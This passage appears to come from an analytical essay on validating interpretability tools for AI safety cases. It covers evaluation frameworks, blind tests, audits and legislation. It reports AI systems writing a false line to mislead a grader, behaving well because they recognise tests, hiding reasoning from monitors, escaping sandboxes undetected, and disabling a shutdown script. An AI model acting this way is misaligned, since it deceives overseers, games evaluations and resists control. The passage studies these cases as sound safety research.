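Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for these checks, in which researchers evaluate interpretability findings on five dimensions and report all five, along with failures and comparisons with simple baselines. Suppose a model favours one country in 80 of 100 test answers, and a team claims that a group of SAE features causes this. The table gives an invented result for each dimension.

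| Dimension | Question | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the tool's importance scores match the measured effects? | A correlation of 0.8 between the two |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the features account for? | Removing them clearly affects 65 of the 80 biased answers |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | 70 per cent of the features reappear with a different random seed |
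| Causal validity | Are the features necessary, sufficient and specific? | Removing them reduces the biased answers from 80 to 20 |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict the model? | People predict 70 per cent of new answers correctly with it and 55 per cent without it |

Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers remove the features. If removal cuts the number of biased answers from 80 to 20, necessity is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. If removing the same number of random features left 76 biased answers, their necessity would be only 0.05. To measure sufficiency, researchers keep the chosen features and replace everything else with reference activations. If the model then gave 40 biased answers, sufficiency would be 40/80, or 0.5. Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with effects on unrelated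 ones, since a removal that damages the whole model would also reduce the bias.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures might be equally good, that nobody has established what scores are high enough, and that testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources. The framework is also hard to apply to a clean reading in a safety case, because most of its measures test a mechanism that researchers have found, and a clean reading leaves them none to remove or isolate. Good scores on planted flaws show that a tool can describe some mechanisms correctly, but measuring its sensitivity requires counting the flaws it misses.

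Barez and colleagues propose that a team should report its coverage by stating how much it examined and by what means. This rule is hard to apply because the fraction examined is hard to define. If a team reads one in four layers and one in ten tokens, it has read 2.5 per cent of the activations in the conversations it tested. This figure may understate coverage, because neighbouring activations share information, but it also excludes every conversation the team did not test. A list of the layers, tokens and test scenarios would be more useful to readers than a single percentage.

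### Supporting a safety case without carrying it

Anthropic's risk reports on real models put less weight on interpretability than the 2024 sketch did, using it as one kind of evidence among several. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) summarizes the company's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people and revealed practical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

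Internal evidence is easier to justify as one of several reasons for a decision than as the main one. If a safety case depends on it, an undetected failure of the tool can invalidate the whole case. Other reasons may still justify the decision, provided that they do not depend on the same tool or assumptions. One test is whether the developer would still release the model without the internal evidence. If not, the case depends on that evidence, even if the developer describes it as only supporting.

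Feakins and colleagues criticize safety cases for frontier AI more broadly. In aerospace, they argue, a system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because aircraft did not crash in tests. Many AI safety cases instead start with a finished model and argue that the developer could find nothing wrong with it. A clean internal reading is evidence of this kind. Feakins and colleagues would begin by listing the hazards and then record what the developer did about each one before, during and after deployment. Someone responsible for the remaining risk would have to decide whether to accept it.

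AI developers cannot follow this advice as fully as aircraft engineers can, because they know much less about which training decisions prevent a hidden objective. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI. So a record of careful training would not replace tests of the finished model, but it could show auditors which objectives the training might have encouraged, and so where to look.

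### What outside auditors would need

Outside auditors can test many of these claims only if developers give them more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Auditors depend more on information from the company at the lower levels, while at the highest they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

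| Level | Status in January 2026 | What it would mean for an internal reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI | Auditors would rely heavily on the company's account of the reading |
| 2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Auditors would have more non-public information with which to check that account |
| 3 | Not yet feasible | Auditors would take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted |
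| 4 | Not yet feasible | Auditors could also rule out selective or false reporting |

The last column applies the levels to interpretability, which is only one part of the audits Brundage and colleagues propose. They recommend giving auditors secure access to model internals, training processes, staff and records of decisions, in proportion to the level of assurance. They also want auditors to choose their own measures rather than only confirm the company's.

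To check an internal reading, auditors would need the activations, the tool, earlier versions of the model and the results of the blind tests. They would also need a log of every analysis the company ran, including those it left out of its report, to rule out selective publication.

Companies have legitimate reasons to protect this material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive parts on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements. They also recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if one of them stopped being true, for example because the company had retrained the model.

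### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none sets a standard for interpretability evidence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators for each new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer could include an internal reading in this summary without giving the tool's error rates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets and security.

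New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. According to Akerman, another law firm, neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins report that from January 2028, frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.

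The Illinois audit checks whether developers keep to their stated protocols, so its usefulness depends largely on what they promise. If a developer's framework promises only that researchers will examine the model's internals, an auditor could confirm that they did so without asking how often their method misses a flaw. The audit would be more useful if the framework promised a blind test with a stated number of models and a maximum error rate.

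European rules also focus on risk assessment and disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws, which generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. Signing commits developers of the most capable models to assess and report serious risks, but this general commitment does not establish that a particular interpretability tool works.

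### Rewriting an overclaimed sentence

Developers can improve their safety cases now by claiming no more than their evidence supports. For example, the sentence "We examined the model's internals and found no hidden objective, so the model is safe to release" leaves out what the team examined, how well the method works and which version of the model the finding applies to. Its conclusion also does not follow, because a model without a hidden objective can still cause serious harm by mistake.

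A bounded version, with invented figures, might read:

> "In version 3 of the model, we read 50 activations from one layer in each of 400 test conversations and found no sign of a hidden objective that held up in follow-up tests. In a blind test on copies of this version, the same team used the same procedure and flagged 26 of 30 copies with planted objectives and 3 of 30 without. We have not tested the procedure on objectives that arise naturally or that depend on a secret trigger. This result supports our decision but is not enough to justify it alone, and it will no longer apply if we retrain the model."

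If readers put the risk of a hidden objective at 10 per cent beforehand, this result would reduce it to about 1.6 per cent, given the measured error rates. However, catching 26 of 30 flawed models is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 72 per cent. At that sensitivity, the risk would be about 3.3 per cent. Both figures assume that a real objective would be as easy to find as the planted ones, and readers who doubt this can use a lower sensitivity.

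A developer that has not run a blind test cannot supply these figures, but it can still describe what it examined and state that it does not know how often the procedure would miss a hidden objective.

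## What would be lost by waiting for validation

The blind tests published so far are too small to show how often interpretability tools miss a flaw. If developers had to run larger tests before using these tools on frontier models, they would go without them until then. How much they would lose depends on what the tools have found, whether other methods would have found it too, and how far researchers could confirm it.

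### Faults that internal tools helped explain

Anthropic's best-documented case is the language switching in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which a natural language autoencoder (NLA) helped researchers trace to faulty training examples. Those examples are the strongest confirmation of the NLA's descriptions, because a person can read them without trusting the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the word "vodka" in one conversation had prompted the idea of Russian. They replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. References to other foreign languages in the descriptions stayed near zero, so the NLA was not naming languages at random.

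In another case, Anthropic's automated behavioural tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of software tools. In one test, it had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer.

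The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, a form of circuit tracing that estimates how much SAE features influence a particular answer. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the problem, had more estimated influence than one for numbers ending in 92. Attribution graphs are approximations too, so this is weaker confirmation than a faulty training example. But they work very differently from a verbaliser, so the two methods are less likely to have made the same mistake.

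In a more serious case, a training transcript shows that Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model was reasoning about a grader and regarded the line as a way to mislead it. Anyone reading the script can confirm that the line is false, but the model wrote none of this reasoning down, so the evidence for its motive comes from the NLA.

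Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning further in Opus 4.6, using the test in which the model gave even numbers because its instructions rewarded them. They succeeded in steering its answers, which suggests that a model can act on an expected reward without mentioning it. However, this was a different model on a toy task, and small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour. The behaviour also did not seem to recur in the public version of the model, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiment.

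In 2025, OpenAI reported a finding with stronger causal evidence. Researchers had already found that training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's team used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training and found a feature that they linked to a "toxic persona". Steering the original model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the misaligned model away from it reduced them. The team had caused the misalignment deliberately, so they were testing the method on a flaw they already knew about.

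In Anthropic's three cases, people could see the Russian replies, the unreported conflict and the false line in the model's output, without looking inside it. Without the NLA, the company would mainly have lost explanations of these problems rather than warnings about them. Explanations matter because a developer that finds the faulty data can correct the cause instead of training the model to suppress one symptom. But the developer might have found that data more slowly by searching for it.

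### Models that recognise a test

Internal tools are harder to replace when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may then behave well without saying why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

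Steering can disturb a model in other ways, as in AuditBench, where steered models confessed to misalignment they did not have. The 8 per cent figure is therefore most informative when compared with the effect of steering equally strongly in random directions. But Anthropic had good reason not to rely on the original 0 per cent, even though the 8 per cent figure was uncertain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. They counted a response if any of fifty sampled descriptions referred to a test. The table gives some of the results, including those Anthropic highlighted when it announced the method. The last column shows how rarely individual descriptions would need to mention a test to produce each result. If each description does so independently with probability q, at least one of the fifty will do so with probability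 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰.

| Where the responses came from | Responses counted as aware | Descriptions that would have to mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% | 1 in 170 |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% | 1 in 290 |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) | 1 in 1,200 |
| Real use of claude.ai | Under 1% | Fewer than 1 in 5,000 |

A verbaliser that invented a reference to a test in only one description in 170 could therefore produce the 26 per cent figure. The low rate in real use is evidence that verbalisers do not invent such references at a constant rate. The two internal coding sessions were also about designing evaluations, so the references in them had some basis. But a verbaliser tends to invent details that fit the theme, and benchmark questions often have a recognisable format, so it might mention a test because of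 the format, whatever the model believed.

The team tried to address this by having Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, so that the model would be less likely to think it was in a test. For instance, Claude turned a chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the differences were within the noise. The rewriting also changed the format of the prompts, so it could not fully separate the two explanations.

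In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompts fixed and steered the activations towards or away from the model's representation of being in a test. The measure moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations. This is evidence that the NLA can report the concept when it is present. But the researchers had changed how much of the concept was in the activations, so the result does not show how much was there before.

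Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparisons. A figure of 26 per cent does not mean the model believed it was in a test 26 per cent of the time. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA also missed test awareness the model had expressed in writing. They accept that asking the model afterwards might also work, but the model could then draw new conclusions from the whole conversation or answer dishonestly.

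If developers stopped using interpretability tools until someone had validated them, the greatest loss would probably be in detecting whether a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Developers would have fewer ways to check for this, so good behaviour in a test would be harder to interpret.

### Why delay costs more now

Developers who waited would have to rely more on what models do and write. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor, often another AI model, can read it. But on 2 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The institute had expected this. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) had drawn on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. By December,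 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning leaves less text for a monitor to read.

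AISI also tested whether models could escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of its test runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16 per cent of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

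OpenAI has found a similar decline. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, the company told its models to change their written reasoning in particular ways. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI is now exploring activation monitoring as one alternative.

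Most of these tests measured what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figures for how often they hide reasoning in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as its predecessor. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could have come from there being less of it to read.

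Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its research priorities partly in response. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Besides declining monitorability, Lindsey cites the need to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use, and to find out why it happened. Investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey wants researchers to evaluate internal monitoring methods as well as improve and deploy them.

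Dario Amodei made a broader case for speed in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought it might take five to ten years to develop the equivalent of a brain scan for AI, but that extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and set a goal for Anthropic of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. This is a strong argument for investing in the research quickly, but it does not justify counting a reading from an unfinished tool towards a release decision. Amodei's own estimate implied that the tools might not be ready in time.

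Developers can also delay their models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. A developer could use such a pause to run blind tests of its interpretability tools, so it would have less need to choose between untested tools and none. But Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so competition limits how much time one company can gain this way.

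### Validation on frontier models

Those who favour early use also argue that nobody can validate the tools properly without running them on frontier models. A small model that never recognises a test can't show whether a tool detects when a model recognises one without saying so, and a model that has to write out its reasoning for all but easy problems can't show whether a tool can follow long unwritten reasoning. Nanda and colleagues hold work on toy models, very small language models and model organisms to a higher standard for a similar reason. They worry that researchers will study oddities of these models that do not carry over to frontier systems.

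The rhyme experiment shows that a test can succeed on one model and fail on another. Replacing the activation outright consistently made the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 end the line with "mouse", but had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6. For Haiku, though, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the layer may explain the difference as much as the model does.

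Researchers may also learn little about a tool's value until they try to use it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly measuring how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Nanda and colleagues now consider this a tactical error, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant for practical use. The team learned far more by testing SAEs on tasks with a clear outcome. For example, they expected classifiers built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

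But running a tool on a frontier model is different from relying on its results. A developer could test an NLA on its newest model for months while leaving the readings out of every safety case. The need to validate tools at frontier scale is therefore a reason to give researchers access to frontier models, and developers can still wait for validation before letting any reading influence a release.

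Some suitable tests are already possible. Nanda and colleagues suggest trying to extract harmful knowledge from a model that has learned to refuse such requests. The developer can establish what the model knows and then measure how much of that knowledge a tool recovers, without planting anything in the model. This would show how much the tool misses on the model being audited, although a refusal is not a hidden objective.

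A large blind test may also take less work than it seems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA trained on one version of a model seemed to work well on versions with further training, although they did not study this carefully. If that holds, a developer would not need to train a separate NLA for each of sixty altered copies.

### The case for waiting

Early use takes computing power and staff away from other safety work. Training an NLA on Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on sixteen specialised processors, not counting the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the compute required could be prohibitive for frontier models. Running the tool also takes a lot of compute, since generating just fifty descriptions uses about 25,000 tokens.

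Staff who are investigating today's incidents cannot also do the slower research that might show which tools to trust. Lindsey's team still prioritizes some basic science, but it now gives less attention to its original aim of fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Developers who expect a long period of rapid progress may regret this, because they will need dependable methods for later, more dangerous models.

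Complex interpretability methods are harder to justify when they perform poorly against simpler ones. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now starts with a problem that matters for safety, tries the simplest methods first and measures whether they work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about the change, uses the Sonnet 4.5 case as an example because simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods. SAEs had not beaten simple steering, despite years of research on them.

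In another of the team's examples, a black-box method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a simulated computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down after it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. White-box methods take a lot of resources to apply to a model of this size, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

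This is good evidence that developers should first try methods that need few resources. But the researchers got their hypothesis from the model's written reasoning, which newer models may not always provide. Comparisons from 2025 could therefore understate the value of internal tools for the models of late 2026. The tools may also have become less accurate on those models, and only new comparisons on the same models would settle the question.

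Nanda's 2025 essay makes a more basic objection, that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Tools such as SAEs leave errors that nobody can explain, and it is very hard to prove that something is absent from a network. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. If Nanda is right, a developer that waits for a tool reliable enough to rule out deception may wait indefinitely.

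Nanda concluded that developers should use interpretability as one of several layers of protection, since he did not expect black-box methods to be reliable either. He and Amodei both support using interpretability tools but disagree about how much certainty the tools could eventually provide, and this disagreement matters most when a tool finds no problem.

### Raising concerns without closing them

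A middle position would let developers use unvalidated tools to raise concerns and suggest experiments, but not to treat a concern as resolved. Anthropic comes close to this by checking NLA findings by other means. Developers could still have made every finding described above, including those from the search for faulty training data and the steering of Sonnet 4.5. This position also fits Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs, which were better at turning up unexpected things than at answering questions researchers already had.

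The rule is hard to follow because a single investigation can both raise a concern and close one. In the arithmetic case, the NLA's descriptions referred to deception when the model gave the answer that conflicted with the tool, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the conflict and was not planning to deceive. That conclusion rests partly on the absence of any earlier mention of deception. The attribution graph supported their account of where 491 came from, but it did not test whether the model had planned to hide the conflict. A developer that followed the rule strictly would report the source of the answer as confirmed and intent as an open question.

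Explanations of misbehaviour need the same care. "The model was confused" is reassuring, and a developer may want to stop investigating once a tool produces that explanation. In the shutdown case, Google DeepMind's researchers tested it by predicting that a clearer instruction would change the behaviour, then checking. That experiment would have been just as informative if the idea had come from an unreliable internal tool.

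A harder problem arises when a developer publishes "nothing found" beside real discoveries. Suppose a system card reports that an NLA exposed four faults, which the company confirmed and fixed, and that the same tool found no sign of a hidden objective. Readers will trust the second statement more because of the first. But the four discoveries do not show how many faults the tool missed. The report would read the same whether the tool found four of five faults or four of fifty. The faults it found, such as a fixation on one language, may also be easier to detect than a hidden objective.

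Leaving out the clean result would also mislead readers, who might assume that nobody had looked. It would be better for the developer to publish it as a bounded claim and state that it did not affect the decision.

A lack of alarms from a tool can also influence an audit without being mentioned in the report. Auditors have limited time and tend to spend it where a tool has raised an alarm, so a model that triggers none may get less testing. Developers could reduce this effect by setting a minimum amount of behavioural testing before anyone runs the interpretability tools, and then using alarms only to add to it.

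A tool can also raise more alarms than a team can investigate. Suppose an NLA produces 500 worrying descriptions and the team has time to follow up 50 of them, chosen at random. If two reflect real problems, the remaining 450 probably contain about 18 more. Unless the team records those 450 as unresolved, it will in effect have dismissed them for lack of time.

Developers are also starting to use interpretability tools while a model is still in training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Early warnings could be very useful during training, since a fault may be easier to correct before it ends. But if a developer keeps changing the training until the warnings stop, it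 may have removed the fault or merely selected a version of the model in which the tool no longer detects it. To find out which, the developer would need to check the model's behaviour with a method that had not guided the changes.

The rule also depends on developers having some other way to resolve a concern. They may not have one for a model that recognises tests, because the obvious check is to steer the model so that it no longer treats the situation as a test, and steering is itself an internal method. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the developer will want to cite that as reassurance, but under the discovery-only rule it would first have to validate the steering. While the concern remained unresolved, the developer would have to delay the release, restrict what the model can do, or accept the risk without claiming that the internal evidence had reduced it.
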